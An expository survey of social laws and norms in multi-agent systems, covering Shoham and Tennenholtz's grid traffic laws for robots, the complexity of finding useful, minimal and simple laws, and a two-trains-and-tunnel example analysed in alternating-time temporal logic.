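# Local rules and norms in multi-agent systems: telling each agent what to do without a global plan

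## What a rule for one agent fixes and what it leaves open

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, robots or people that act in the same environment, each choosing its own actions. Its designer wants some result from the whole system, such as deliveries that arrive and robots that do not collide. The designer can plan every move in the system, or write rules for the individual agents that produce the result while each agent pursues its own goals. Computer scientists have worked on the second approach since the early 1990s, at first with mobile robots in mind.

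Tasks that a mobile robot could manage alone become difficult when several robots share the same corridors. Their paths cross, one robot carries off an object that another needs, or a narrow passage gets blocked. Some loads also take two robots to lift. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, start from this situation and reject two ways of handling it.

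The first puts a single programmer in charge of all the robots, who must foresee every interaction among them. Shoham and Tennenholtz object that one person is unlikely to control every robot in a building, and that robots come and go, so somebody would have to reprogram the whole fleet at each arrival. They also point out that appointing such a programmer does not by itself solve the problem, because he still has no method for the job. In *Artificial Social Systems*, Moses and Tennenholtz consider a central controller that directs the agents while they run. The communication, synchronisation and processing this requires grow steeply with the number of agents and tasks, and the system depends on the controller and the lines to it continuing to work.

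At the opposite extreme, everyone programs their robots freely, and the robots resolve conflicts as they arise. Two robots on a collision course can appeal to a traffic controller, or they can negotiate and each move slightly to the right. Shoham and Tennenholtz don't object to either method, but they worry that without constraints set in advance, requests may overwhelm the controller or the robots may have to negotiate at every step.

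The proposed alternative is for each robot to keep to the right of the path, as cars do on many roads. This prevents head-on collisions without arbitration or negotiation. Each programmer gives up plans that use the left side, but can count on oncoming robots staying off the side their own robot uses.

The two rejected answers are the ends of a continuum. It runs from a law that dictates each robot's every move, leaving the individual programmer no freedom, to a law that forbids nothing, which Shoham and Tennenholtz call the vacuous law. "Keep right" lies between them, as do most rules that anyone would want to write.

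### Agents, states and joint actions

An agent is a program, robot or person that chooses its own actions in a shared environment. Shoham and Tennenholtz deliberately keep their agents simple, with only a state and actions that change it, so that all the complexity in the model comes from having many agents. A state is a complete description, within the model, of the situation at one moment. Usage varies; Moses and Tennenholtz, for example, give each agent a local state and call the list of all local states a configuration. A joint action is the list of actions that the agents take at the same step. A global plan specifies what every agent in the system does and when.

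A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020) note in *Social rules for agent systems* that researchers agree on little beyond that, before settling for a simplified classification. A social law is a narrower kind of rule, a set of restrictions on actions that the designer fixes before the system runs, assuming that all agents will obey. Norms do not always carry that assumption. An agent can break a norm, and the designer may have planned for that.

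Much of this literature uses the concurrent game structure to connect what one agent does with what happens to all of them. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman define this structure in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* for systems made of interacting components. It has a finite set of states and a fixed number of players, each with at least one available move in every state. All players move at the same time, and the combination of their moves determines the next state. Labels on the states record which facts hold there ("robot 1 is at the door"), so one can ask whether a fact will ever come true or will always stay true.

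Two robots approach each other in a corridor with two lanes. Each can keep to its own right or its own left, which makes four joint actions. They pass if both keep right or both keep left. In the other two cases they end up in the same lane and collide. Neither robot can guarantee a safe passage alone, because whichever side it picks, the other can pick a side that leads to a crash, but together they can guarantee one. Alur and colleagues built a logic for statements of this kind. Its characteristic formula is true when a coalition, meaning any subset of the agents, can bring about a result whatever the remaining agents do.

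Now forbid the left. One joint action remains, and each robot can count on getting through.

Shoham and Tennenholtz build this effect into the description of an action. Their transition function takes a state *s*, an action *a* and the law in force, and returns the set of states that may follow. This is a compromise between using full information about the other agents and using none. When a car turns left at an intersection, predicting the exact result takes the states and actions of all the other cars, which is a lot of work, while ignoring them shows only that the car will either complete the turn or crash. A stricter law can never enlarge the set of states that may follow, and for a forbidden action the set is empty. In the corridor, the action "keep right" leads to {pass, crash} under the vacuous law and to {pass} once the law binds both robots.

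The single programmer has a hard time because there are so many joint actions to consider. A robot on a grid has up to five moves, since it can go in any of four directions or stand still. Ten such robots have up to 5¹⁰ joint actions in a single state, which is nearly ten million.

### How strict the law should be

In Moses and Tennenholtz's formal version, each agent *i* has a set *A*ᵢ(*s*) of actions it can physically perform in its state *s*, and a social law replaces that set with a subset *A*′ᵢ(*s*). The law may prevent an agent from reaching some goals, but it may also make other goals reachable because it restricts everybody else. In their example of an intersection, as long as a waiting agent may pull out at any moment, no other agent has a plan that guarantees a safe crossing. Such a plan exists only when a law forbids the waiting agent to pull out.

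A designer can make a law too liberal or too strict. Under a very liberal law, each agent has many strategies, but other agents' strategies can defeat most of them. Under a very strict law, such as a ban on all motion, agents rarely or never collide but may be unable to achieve their goals. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for a workable compromise the golden mean problem, and they expect a given system to usually have many acceptable solutions. They also acknowledge that the compromise is partly a decision about whose goals count. A law that makes people queue for the bus, for example, defeats the goal of boarding first by design.

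A later answer, *Conservative Social Laws* by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, leans towards the vacuous end. It argues that a good law is the smallest change from existing practice that achieves the objective, because people accept and adopt such a law more readily. This reasoning is about human societies, which the paper takes as the inspiration for social laws in software. It is less clear whether it applies to a fleet of robots whose programmers will install whatever the building requires, although a small change does leave more existing programs working.

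### Three forms of rule

Rules for a single agent differ in how much of its behavior they determine and in what the agent needs in order to apply them.

A *prohibition* removes some actions and leaves the agent to choose among the rest. In a building where robots keep right, a robot at a junction may still go straight on, turn or stop. Shoham and Tennenholtz write such a law as a set of pairs, each an action together with the condition under which nobody may take it. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) instead uses the condition to mark the states in which an agent may take the action, and allows any action the law does not mention. It also requires, as is common in this literature, that every agent keep at least one action in every state. If a law would take away all of an agent's actions in some state, the law does not apply to that agent there,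 with the odd result that the agent may do anything it is physically able to do, just as if the designer had forbidden nothing in that state.

An *action function* assigns one action to each state. A small example is "On each square of the loop, move to the next square clockwise." Similarly, one of Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws sends every robot along a single fixed route through the whole grid. Mathematically, an action function is the same as a plan in Moses and Tennenholtz's sense, which assigns one of an agent's available actions to each of its states. However, an agent chooses its plan from those the law permits, whereas the designer chooses the action function and leaves the agent no choice.

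If every agent has an action function, the starting state determines everything that happens afterwards, and the local rules together fix as much as a global plan would. Yet the designer doesn't have to name any particular robot, and a newcomer can load the same function and join the loop if there is a free square. This suggests that the continuum from dictation to the vacuous law measures only the freedom left to the agents, not how much the designer has to know about them. A rule can be very strict even if the designer knows very little about which agents are present.

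Whether a rule is a prohibition or an action function also depends on how finely the model divides up the actions. Tennenholtz (1998) describes a convention as the special case of a social law that determines one particular joint action, and gives keeping to the right of the road as an example. This is correct in the two-lane corridor, where banning "left" leaves only "right". In a building where robots also choose routes and departure times, the same ban leaves almost everything open.

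Under a *report-dependent rule*, an agent's action depends on what other agents communicate. Suppose two robots meet at a door that admits one at a time. Each asks the other for its battery level, and the robot with the lower level goes first. If the levels are equal, the robot leaving the room goes first. The designer's model describes only the robots' positions, so the same robot can go first on Monday and wait on Tuesday in the same state. Prohibitions and action functions are state-based rules, because the state alone determines what the agent may or must do. The door rule is a communication-based local rule, which specifies whom the agent consults in a given state and which action follows from the answers.

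If the battery levels are written into the state, the rule becomes an ordinary state-based function, but the designer then has to model everything that might ever matter, and each robot has to be able to observe it in the others. Asking is easier, and it works for facts that no sensor can reach from outside. The remaining difficulty is predicting what the system will do as a whole. *A formal framework for reasoning about agents' independence in self-organizing multi-agent systems* (Luo, Liao and Meyer, 2025) starts from the observation that designers find this hard because the link between local and global behaviour is complex.

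### Guidance as well as limits

Suppose the only rule at a crossing is to give way to any robot coming from the right. If four robots arrive at the same moment from four sides, each has another on its right, so all four obey the rule and wait indefinitely. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that naive rules of this kind quickly produce deadlocks. This one does so because it specifies what each robot must avoid without requiring any robot to act.

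"Keep right" does better because excluding the left side also settles where the robot should drive. An action function gives complete guidance, since the agent looks up its state and finds its next move. A prohibition can give weaker guidance by narrowing the search. Moses and Tennenholtz list this among the benefits of a social law, along with shorter plans and the ability to reach goals that no plan could guarantee before. Planning is easier when an agent has fewer options to consider and fewer harmful actions by others to guard against.

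Mellema and colleagues go further and argue that rules enter into an agent's deliberation and motivate its actions as well as constraining them. For example, a cyclist who means to respect the traffic rules leaves home early for a meeting because riding legally takes longer. No traffic rule requires leaving early, but the cyclist decides to do so by taking the rules into account when planning the trip.

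They also count standardising behaviour among the most important functions of social rules, because it lets people form expectations about one another and use them to plan. They take their account of conventions from the philosopher David Lewis, for whom a pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if it is common knowledge in the population that everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. The proviso is important because it means nobody has to think keeping right is better than keeping left. The account needs some adjustment for robots. When "keep right" is wired into a robot, the programmer, rather than the robot, forms the expectations and uses them when writing the route planner.

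Agents can also settle on a convention without a designer. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) study agents that meet repeatedly and adjust their behaviour after each encounter, and prove that under certain conditions one way of adjusting is guaranteed to lead them all to a rational convention.

### What the designer may not know

An agent's internals include its goals, its preferences, the urgency of its task, and the program that runs it. A designer who writes rules for others often cannot see any of these.

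Shoham and Tennenholtz's example is the Gofer project at Stanford, which aimed to put a hundred or so mobile robots in a planned Information Sciences building. Members of the department would program the robots individually, much as they used their workstations. In *Indoor Automation with Many Mobile Robots*, Caloud, Choi and colleagues (1992) present their solutions at the time to problems such as task planning and scheduling for many robots. The example of a hundred robots programmed by a hundred different people makes the difficulty clear, and it involves several distinct kinds of ignorance.

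The designer may not know the *program*, since someone else wrote the route planner and may change it next week. A rule about outward behavior still works fairly well, because "stay off the left side" applies however the robot calculates its route.

Ignorance of *private information* is different, because it can remain even when the designer has written all the code. Moses and Tennenholtz describe an automated warehouse in which fifty robots fetch and store products and serve tens of customers at a time. One firm may well own all fifty robots and know their software, but when it writes the rules it does not know which customer will be in a hurry on a given afternoon. A state-based rule has to work whichever customer is in a hurry. A report-dependent rule can use that information when an agent reports it, but this adds a new risk, because an agent may have been programmed to report whatever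 gives it priority.

Lastly, the designer may not know *who will take part*. In an open system, agents built by different parties can join and leave. (Alur and colleagues use "open system" to mean a system whose behaviour depends on its environment.) Publishing every program would not help, since the rules must also work for robots that nobody has built yet. A rule such as "robot 7 goes before robot 12" becomes useless as soon as robot 12 leaves and two others arrive. Designers usually address rules to positions or roles instead. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, follow earlier work in noting that one can design an organisation without considering which agents will fill its roles, and can build agents without knowing which organisation they will join. When the agents change, anything the designer has already proved about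 the system may no longer hold. Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021), in *Reasoning about the Dynamics of Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*, ask what can be carried over from the verification of the original system after such a change.

A designer can write a law without knowing the agents' goals and plans, but it is much harder to write one without knowing what they can sense and do, because any law depends on the agents having certain abilities. Shoham and Tennenholtz give the example of a law against littering in public places, which is pointless unless people can recognise both litter and public places. A rule about giving way likewise needs robots that can detect each other. In their general model, Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that all agents have the same possible states and the same set of actions ("the same hardware"), though they regard this assumption as convenient, not essential.

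### When an agent might not obey

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that all programmers abide by the social laws. A designer who is unwilling to assume this can back up a norm in two ways. Regimentation makes a violation impossible, for example by blocking the forbidden action or message. Enforcement leaves the violation possible but detects it and sanctions the agent responsible.

In a model made of states and transitions, regimentation deletes the transitions that lead to a violation. Enforcement keeps them but changes what follows, so that a self-interested agent has a reason to avoid them. Mellema and colleagues give the example of a school that regiments a ban on cars in front of its gate by putting up a barrier. A library cannot regiment the return of books, as Grossi and colleagues observe, and has to rely on fines and a stop on further loans. Where both are possible, the choice is not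 obvious, because regimentation makes the system more predictable but also more rigid. Rigidity is a drawback when the norm's writer failed to foresee a situation in which breaking it would have been sensible.

Some laws need little support of either kind. Tennenholtz calls a social law stable if it is irrational for an agent to deviate from it. Keeping right comes close to this without help from a designer. If a robot drives on the left in a building where all the others keep right, it soon meets one of them head-on, which gives its programmer a good reason to correct it even without a fine.

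## Robots on a grid: traffic laws written before the robots run

To find out what a law could achieve on a larger scale than the two-lane corridor, Shoham and Tennenholtz chose an idealised building, a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns that could be the aisles of a supermarket or a warehouse. Each of *m* robots occupies one cell, and at each tick of a common clock it moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Two robots in the same cell have collided. A move takes one unit of time and one unit of energy, except that a robot starting from rest needs *c* units of each, where *c* is greater than 1. Standing still takes time but no energy.

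At random times a robot receives a target cell, which it must reach but may leave immediately. The robot's own programmer decides how it plans its route, and the designer provides only the traffic law. The law must prevent all collisions and still let each robot reach any target. Shoham and Tennenholtz want laws for the grid that make negotiation and arbitration entirely unnecessary.

### One loop through every cell

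If the robots cannot detect each other, Traffic Law 1 makes them all drive without stopping along one closed path through the whole grid. Rows count from the bottom, columns from the left, and *n* is even. Robots in the rightmost column move up. Elsewhere, they move right on odd rows and left on even rows, except that they move down in the leftmost column of even rows and in the second column from the right of odd rows.

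Taken literally, this wording goes wrong in two cells. The bottom row is odd, so a robot in its second cell from the right would have to drive down and off the grid. It must continue to the right instead. A robot in the top right corner cannot go up, and must turn left. With these two exceptions, a robot on a 4 by 4 grid visits the cells in this order:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
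|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

After cell 16 the robot drives down to cell 1 and starts again. If robots start in cells 3, 4 and 12, one tick later they are in cells 4, 5 and 13. The robot from cell 3 enters cell 4 just as the robot ahead leaves it. Because all robots advance together, the gaps between them never change, so they cannot collide, whatever their targets are.

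The robot in cell 3 takes longer if its target is cell 2, directly behind it. It needs 13 steps to reach cell 16, one more to reach cell 1 and another to reach cell 2, for a total of 15. On an *n* by *n* grid, the worst case is *n*² − 1 steps, or 9,999 when *n* is 100. Shoham and Tennenholtz give the guarantee as O(*n*²), meaning that the time grows at most in proportion to *n*².

The loop is also the reason *n* has to be even. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so a loop contains as many black cells as white ones. A grid with an odd side has one more cell of one colour than of the other, so no loop can include every cell.

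Traffic Law 1 lies at the dictating end of the continuum of laws, and even a robot without a target has to keep circling.

### One-way lanes and blocks

Traffic Law 2 is less rigid but requires more capable robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that each robot can detect others in the adjacent cells, including diagonal ones.

Shoham and Tennenholtz reject one simple use of this ability, which is to number the robots and give each its own time slot in which it alone may move to a free neighbouring cell. Robots could still block each other, and with *m* robots taking turns, a trip that would take a lone robot *t* steps would take on the order of *mt*. The timetable would also need changing whenever a robot joined or left.

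Traffic Law 2 lays a coarser grid over the original one. The lines of the coarse grid are one-way traffic lanes, which separate blocks of 2*m* by 2*m* cells. A robot with a target in a distant block first travels along these lanes. Odd rows of the coarse grid lead right and even rows left, while odd columns lead down and even columns up. The robot may turn between rows and columns at most *k* times before it leaves the lanes, where *k* is a small constant. It may stop only if the robot in front has stopped or another part of the law requires it to.

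When two robots are both one cell away from a junction, the one that got there first enters first. If they arrived together, the robot on the column has priority. Only two lanes lead into any junction, because lanes are one-way, so this tie-break always picks one robot. This prevents the deadlock in which four robots all give way to the right. The lanes around a block also have roughly 8*m* cells, so *m* robots can never fill them and form a closed ring in which no robot can move.

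Once the robot reaches the block that contains its target, it has to follow a prescribed procedure:

1. It enters at the left end of the block's lowest inner row and drives to the right.
2. If it finds another robot directly in front of it, or when it reaches the right end of the row, it stops and waits for 2*n* + *cmk* time units. If it stopped early, it then continues to the right end.
3. From there it must reach the top left corner of the block in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps, keeping off the cells that the law reserves for entering and leaving.
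4. From the corner it takes a fixed path out of the block. The point where it rejoins the lanes counts as another junction, with the same rules of priority.

Shoham and Tennenholtz admit that the law may look strange at first, though all of it except the rule for the blocks resembles everyday traffic. That rule is there because of the requirement of *exactly* 4*m* − 2 steps, which is also the distance to the corner. Every move therefore has to go up or left, but the robot's programmer chooses the order of the moves and can pick a route through the target. The robot gets one step closer to the corner at every tick, so if two robots are heading there, the one that entered the block earlier stays ahead by the same margin. Two robots at different distances from the corner cannot be in the same cell, so neither needs to know the other's route.

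### What the robots gain and what it costs

If a robot alone on the grid could reach its target in *t* time units, Traffic Law 2 guarantees it a plan that takes *t* + 2*n* + o(*n*) time units, where o(*n*) becomes negligible compared with *n* as the grid grows. A trip that would take *n* units alone therefore takes about 3*n*. The extra energy is much smaller, since a waiting robot can switch off its engine and sensors. For targets far enough away that *m* is negligible compared with *t*, the robot uses *t* + o(*t*) units of energy, hardly more than it would alone.

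Both results require the robots to be sparse. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume *m* = O(√*n*), so a grid with sides four times as long can hold only about twice as many robots. They also note that the results are close to optimal only if *m* is negligible compared with *n*.

These results are for large grids, and on a modest one the terms they neglect can make up most of the total. Southey's *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents* simulated a slightly modified version of the law with 8 robots on a 48 by 48 grid, divided into nine blocks of 16 by 16. No two robots collided in ten million cycles. On average, however, a robot took about 158 cycles to reach a target and drove about 129 cells, whereas a robot that ignored the law and took the shortest path needed about 31. The near-optimal energy figure doesn't apply to trips this short, because the detour through a block is longer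 than the direct route.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also consider dropping the long wait inside the blocks. If robots can restart easily, say with *c* = 1.5, a trip then takes only about *ct* time units. They conclude that robots that accelerate quickly and waste little energy doing so might be a better investment than a sophisticated communication scheme.

The law leaves each robot a good deal to decide. A robot with several targets has to choose the order in which to visit them, a variant of the travelling salesman problem. The best order may depend on deadlines or the value of a delivery, which the designer doesn't know. Once a robot has chosen its next target, the guarantee holds regardless of what the other robots are trying to do.

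For denser traffic, with *m* below *n* but growing in proportion to it, Shoham and Tennenholtz treat the whole grid as a single block. Each robot starts in the bottom row, near the right-hand corner, and moves up and left to the top left corner by any shortest route that stays out of the top row until it reaches that corner. It then drives right along the top row, down the rightmost column and back to its starting point. Every lap takes 4*n* − 4 steps whichever route the robot picks, and the robot reaches each cell on its route after a fixed number of steps, so robots that start in different cells of the bottom row never meet. A robot can reach any target within 4*n* time units without sensing anything or stopping. However, it cannot turn back mid-lap, so a robot with several targets may need several laps.

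Later protocols allow far more robots. Grossi, Pietracaprina and Pucci (1998) presented one that handles a number of robots proportional to the number of cells, and Pietracaprina and Pucci (2002), in *Optimal deterministic protocols for mobile robots on a grid*, covered grids where all but a small fixed fraction of the cells hold a robot. If each robot has at most *d* targets and no two robots share one, they all finish in O(*n*√*d*) time on an *n* by *n* grid. Pietracaprina and Pucci prove that no protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their robots can detect only neighbours, as under Traffic Law 2, and must meet a stricter safety condition, which forbids two robots from passing along the same stretch of aisle at the same time.

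### Useful laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote the grid laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer could find such a law from a description of the agents, which requires defining what makes a law good.

In their general model, each prohibition in a law is a pair (*a*, *φ*) that forbids the action *a* in every state where the condition *φ* holds. A law has at most one such pair for each action. A legal plan assigns to every state an action that the law allows there. Since the other agents' behaviour affects what happens next, the same plan can lead to different sequences of states, each called an execution of the plan.

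The designer then marks some states as *focal*, meaning that agents may need to travel between them, as with the loading points of a warehouse. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states *s*₁ and *s*₂, an agent has a legal plan that, when started in *s*₁, reaches *s*₂ in every execution. The plan can't rely on other agents happening to keep out of the way, but it can react to what happens, because it prescribes an action for whichever state the agent ends up in.

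On the grid every cell can be a target, so all positions are focal. Both traffic laws let a robot reach any position from any other. A ban on motion fails because it leaves a robot no plan for reaching another position, and the vacuous law fails because another robot can make any plan fail. This definition covers only what agents can reach. Later authors often state a law's objective in temporal logic instead, which can also express that something must never happen.

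### Why a useful law is hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds a useful law that fast. Here the size depends on the number of states an agent can be in, written *n* in the rest of the complexity results.

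The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a problem about laws. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not-*z*", each made of three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes all the clauses true.

For each clause *i*, the translation creates a state *i* from which the agent tries to reach state *i* + 1. Each literal becomes an action. Action *x* moves the agent forward from state *i* only if *x* occurs in clause *i* and the law forbids the action not-*x*. One additional action always returns the agent to state 1. The focal states include state 1 and the final state, so a useful law must let the agent get from state 1 to the final state through the states for all the clauses.

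If a formula contains the clauses "*x* or *y* or not-*z*" and "not-*x* or not-*y* or not-*z*", a designer might forbid not-*x* so that the agent can use *x* to get past the first clause. The agent then cannot use not-*x* at the second clause, so the law has to provide another way forward, for example by forbidding *z* so that not-*z* works. A law that gets the agent through every clause corresponds to an assignment that makes every clause true, and vice versa. A fast method for finding useful laws would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Although the agent's route is very simple, choosing prohibitions that fit together is hard because each one makes some actions effective and removes another.

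Shoham and Tennenholtz don't see the result as entirely negative. Agents plan all the time, but a designer has to find the law only once, before the system runs, so a long computation is acceptable. A designer may also recognise a good law without working through the agents' plans, just as people can see that keeping right is useful without simulating drivers' routes.

They also look for conditions that make the problem easier. They start with a bounded version in which only O(log *n*) transitions can change any given state, so an agent has few effective options at each point. This version is still NP-complete. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if three further restrictions hold together:

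- The number of focal states stays below a fixed constant.
- Between any two focal states there is a legal plan whose executions all visit the same sequence of states.
- Between any two focal states there is a legal plan that arrives within O(log *n* / log log *n*) steps.

If any one of these is missing, the bounded problem is NP-complete again.

The odd-looking limit on the number of steps comes from counting paths. The algorithm searches outwards from each focal state and records, along with each action, the prohibitions on which its effect depends. It abandons a path that uses an action the path itself has already required the law to forbid. With about log *n* options at each step and log *n* / log log *n* steps, the number of paths is

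(log *n*)^(log *n* / log log *n*) = *n*.

With the constants hidden in the O-notation, this becomes a fixed power of *n*, which is still polynomial. The number of focal states is constant, so the algorithm can then try all combinations of paths between them.

Shoham and Tennenholtz take no position on whether the restrictions are acceptable in practice, though they expect them to be reasonable in some applications. Their own grid doesn't satisfy the restrictions, because every cell is a possible target, so the number of focal states grows with the grid, and because the trip between opposite corners is far longer than the logarithm of the number of cells.

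A computer can also find a useful law in polynomial time under a different restriction, which concerns the agents' internal structure. A robot's state might consist of its location, its orientation and the position of its arm. The restriction is that each agent has O(log *n*) such components, each with a constant number of states, and that only a constant number of laws affect any one component. A law about closing windows, for instance, doesn't affect a robot's location.

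Designers can also give up generality and exploit the geometry of a particular setting. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) presents an algorithm that generates useful laws for grid-like environments with arbitrary obstacles. The only condition is that the environment is 2-connected, meaning that the remaining cells stay connected when any single cell is blocked.

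### Minimal laws

A useful law can still be stricter than necessary. Traffic Law 1, for example, is useful but makes a robot tour the entire grid to reach the cell behind it. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) therefore look for a way to choose among useful laws. They also add safety goals, such as the absence of collisions, to the definition of usefulness. These goals must hold whatever the agents do within the law.

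Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a useful law *minimal* if removing any one or more of its prohibitions would make it useless. They expect systems whose laws forbid less to cope better with changes in the agents' goals, abilities or environment, because the agents have more ways to adapt. They also suggest that such laws may be easier to enforce.

In one example, robots move between stations on a circular assembly line. In each time step, a robot can move one station clockwise, move one station anticlockwise or stay. It can see whether the two stations on either side of it are free. The obvious law requires every robot to move clockwise in every step. This prevents collisions and gets each robot to any station eventually, but it leaves the robots no choice of action.

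The relaxed law has two prohibitions. A robot may not stay where it is if another robot is at the station directly behind it (anticlockwise), and it may not move anticlockwise unless the two stations behind it are both free. It may always move clockwise.

Suppose robots A, B and C are at stations 3, 4 and 7 of a ring of ten stations, numbered clockwise. B has A directly behind it, so it must move to station 5. C has two free stations behind it, so it may choose any action. Even if C backs up to station 6 while A advances to station 4, the three robots end up side by side without colliding. In the next step, B and C each have a robot directly behind them, so both must move clockwise.

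This law is minimal because lifting a restriction would mean imposing another. If B were allowed to stay at station 4, for example, A could run into it by moving clockwise, so the designer would have to forbid A that move, and the new law would not count as smaller. A minimal law isn't necessarily the best one. Reversing all the directions gives another minimal law for the same ring, and nothing in the definition makes either one preferable.

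Relaxing a law can also hurt agents that already have a working plan. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe two agents that can each choose *a* or *b*, where the only bad outcome occurs if agent 1 chooses *b* and agent 2 chooses *a*. If the law forbids agent 1 to choose *b*, agent 2 can safely choose either. If the designer lifts the prohibition, the law remains useful, since agent 1 can rely on *a* and agent 2 on *b*. But agent 2 can no longer rely on *a*, and if its programmer had chosen *a*, somebody has to rewrite the program. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore define a second kind of minimality, which considers only relaxations under which every plan that worked before still works.

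Deciding whether a designer can safely lift even one prohibition is NP-hard. When one agent gains an option, the others may need new plans that work whether or not it uses the option, and they may not find out which until they are already acting. But Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where each of two agents has one predefined plan to protect. It forbids an action only where that action would stop the other agent from following its plan.

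### Simple laws

The relaxed law for the ring requires robots to see two stations back, while "always clockwise" works for a robot with no sensors. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz base a second criterion, *simplicity*, on this difference. They group an agent's states by the actions the law allows in them, and call one useful law simpler than another if it merges some of the other's groups without splitting any. "Always clockwise" has one group. The relaxed law has three, because a robot must distinguish a neighbour directly behind it, a neighbour two stations behind, and two free stations.

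A simple law still works when sensors are poor or break down. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give the example of overtaking on a two-lane country road. A law that allows overtaking when there is no oncoming traffic is reasonable as long as drivers can see the road ahead. At night with unreliable headlamps, a complete ban would probably be better, though it restricts drivers more.

A law on the grid can be both minimal and simple, which is impossible in the ring. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz take a variant of the law that treats the whole grid as one block, with robots moving up or left through the interior and along a fixed route around part of the edge. They prove that simplifying this law or lifting any of its prohibitions would make it no longer useful. Whether more flexibility requires better sensors therefore depends on the layout. Deciding whether any useful law with a single group exists is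 again NP-hard in general.

### What the designer has to know

To write these laws, the designer has to know that all the robots keep to the same clock and how far they can see. To set the waiting time in Traffic Law 2, the designer also has to know how long the robots take to restart. Most of the grid laws also require each robot to know its own position.

The designer must know the possible goals, which the general model represents as focal states, but not which robot will have which goal or when. If somebody later wants the robots to visit a place the designer did not mark as focal, the law may forbid every plan that would get them there.

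Traffic Law 2 also depends on the number of robots, since *m* determines both the size of the blocks and the waiting time. A designer who expects more robots later can set *m* to the largest number the building will ever hold, so that robots can come and go without anyone redrawing the lanes. This makes the blocks larger and the waits longer from the start.

Finally, every robot must be both willing and able to obey the law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz point out that a robot with a faulty sensor may break the law because it cannot tell which state it is in. Under Traffic Law 1, a single robot that stops is enough to cause a collision, because the robot behind it cannot see it and has to keep moving.

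## Two trains and one tunnel: a rule on states against a rule on reports

Under the traffic laws for the grid, a robot with an urgent delivery waits at a junction just as long as one whose delivery isn't urgent. A much smaller system, with only two trains, shows what changes when the agents' own reports decide who goes first. The trains run in opposite directions around a circuit. Each has its own track for most of the way, but the tracks merge into one in a narrow tunnel. If both trains are in the tunnel at once, they crash.

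This is the running example of van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, in *Social Laws in Alternating Time*. A train is either away from the tunnel, waiting at the entrance or inside, which gives nine states for the pair. At each step it moves on to its next position or stays where it is. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*, write out all the transitions. A crash can follow directly from only three states:

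| Current state | Neither moves | Only westbound moves | Only eastbound moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both waiting | Both waiting | Westbound in tunnel | Eastbound in tunnel | Crash |
| Eastbound waiting, westbound in tunnel | No change | Westbound away, eastbound waiting | Crash | Westbound away, eastbound in tunnel |
| Eastbound in tunnel, westbound waiting | No change | Crash | Eastbound away, westbound waiting | Eastbound away, westbound in tunnel |

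### A law on states

Van der Hoek and colleagues propose a law with one prohibition for each of these states. When both trains are waiting, the eastbound train may not move. When one train is in the tunnel and the other is waiting, the waiting train may not move.

The law forbids slightly more than it has to. If one train enters the tunnel at the same step as the other leaves, they don't crash. But the waiting train has to choose its action before it knows whether the other will leave, so the law makes it wait one step longer. There are 32 transitions out of the eight states without a crash. The law deletes six, of which three end in a crash and three are harmless.

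Atkinson and Bench-Capon ask what the trains would do without a law. They give each train two values, safety and progress, and let it weigh the arguments for and against moving. When both are waiting, a prudent train, which puts safety first, has no good argument for entering the tunnel because it cannot be sure the other will wait. The other train reasons the same way, so neither moves. The deadlock ends only when one of them becomes reckless and puts progress first, and if both do so at once they crash. Consideration for others makes the deadlock harder to break, since a train that cares about the other's safety will stay put even if it is reckless about its own.

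The law ends the deadlock by removing the uncertainty. It favours the westbound train, but the eastbound train also gets through sooner than it would if both stood waiting.

### Effectiveness, feasibility and synthesis

In the framework of van der Hoek and colleagues, a social law consists of an objective and a behavioural constraint. The objective is a formula of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur and colleagues built to express what coalitions of agents can bring about. The constraint lists, for each action, the states in which agents may not perform it. The designer implements the constraint by deleting the forbidden transitions from the model.

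The *effectiveness* problem is to decide whether a given law achieves its objective, meaning that the objective holds in every state the system can still reach under the law. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model and can be done with existing model checkers, which are programs that test whether a formula is true in a model.

If the objective is only that the trains never crash, the tunnel law is effective, but so is a law that forbids both trains ever to move. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore add a requirement that a train be able to get from "away" to the entrance, from the entrance safely into the tunnel, and from the tunnel back out at the next step. Here "able" means that the train has a strategy that works whatever the other train does. The original law doesn't meet this requirement, because a train may stay in the tunnel forever and block the other. Their improved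 law also forbids lingering in the tunnel, and they describe it as effective.

Strictly, the rule needs one more restriction. When both trains are waiting, the eastbound train may not move, but the westbound train may stand still. As long as it does, the eastbound train cannot enter the tunnel. The designer can prevent this by forbidding the westbound train to stand still in that state. The crossing where four robots all give way has the same fault.

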